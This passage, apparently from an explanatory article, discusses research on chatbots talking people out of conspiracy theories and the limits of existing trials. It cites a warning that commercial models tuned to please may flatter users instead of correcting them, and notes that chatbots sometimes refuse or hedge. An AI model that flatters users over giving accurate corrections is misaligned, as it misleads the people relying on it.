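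That would also be closer to ordinary use. Chatbots without special instructions usually counter famous conspiracy theories but sometimes refuse or hedge. In The Wall Street Journal's *How AI Talks People Out of Conspiracy Theories* (2026), Rand said that the information from commercial models seemed fairly good, but warned that these models are also meant to give replies people like. He said it was unclear how far they would correct users rather than flatter them. Believers may also never start such a conversation unless a researcher pays them to.

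None of the trials varied the training text, so they cannot show whether forum answers make a model better or worse at debunking. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to a chatbot trained with forum text or one trained without it.
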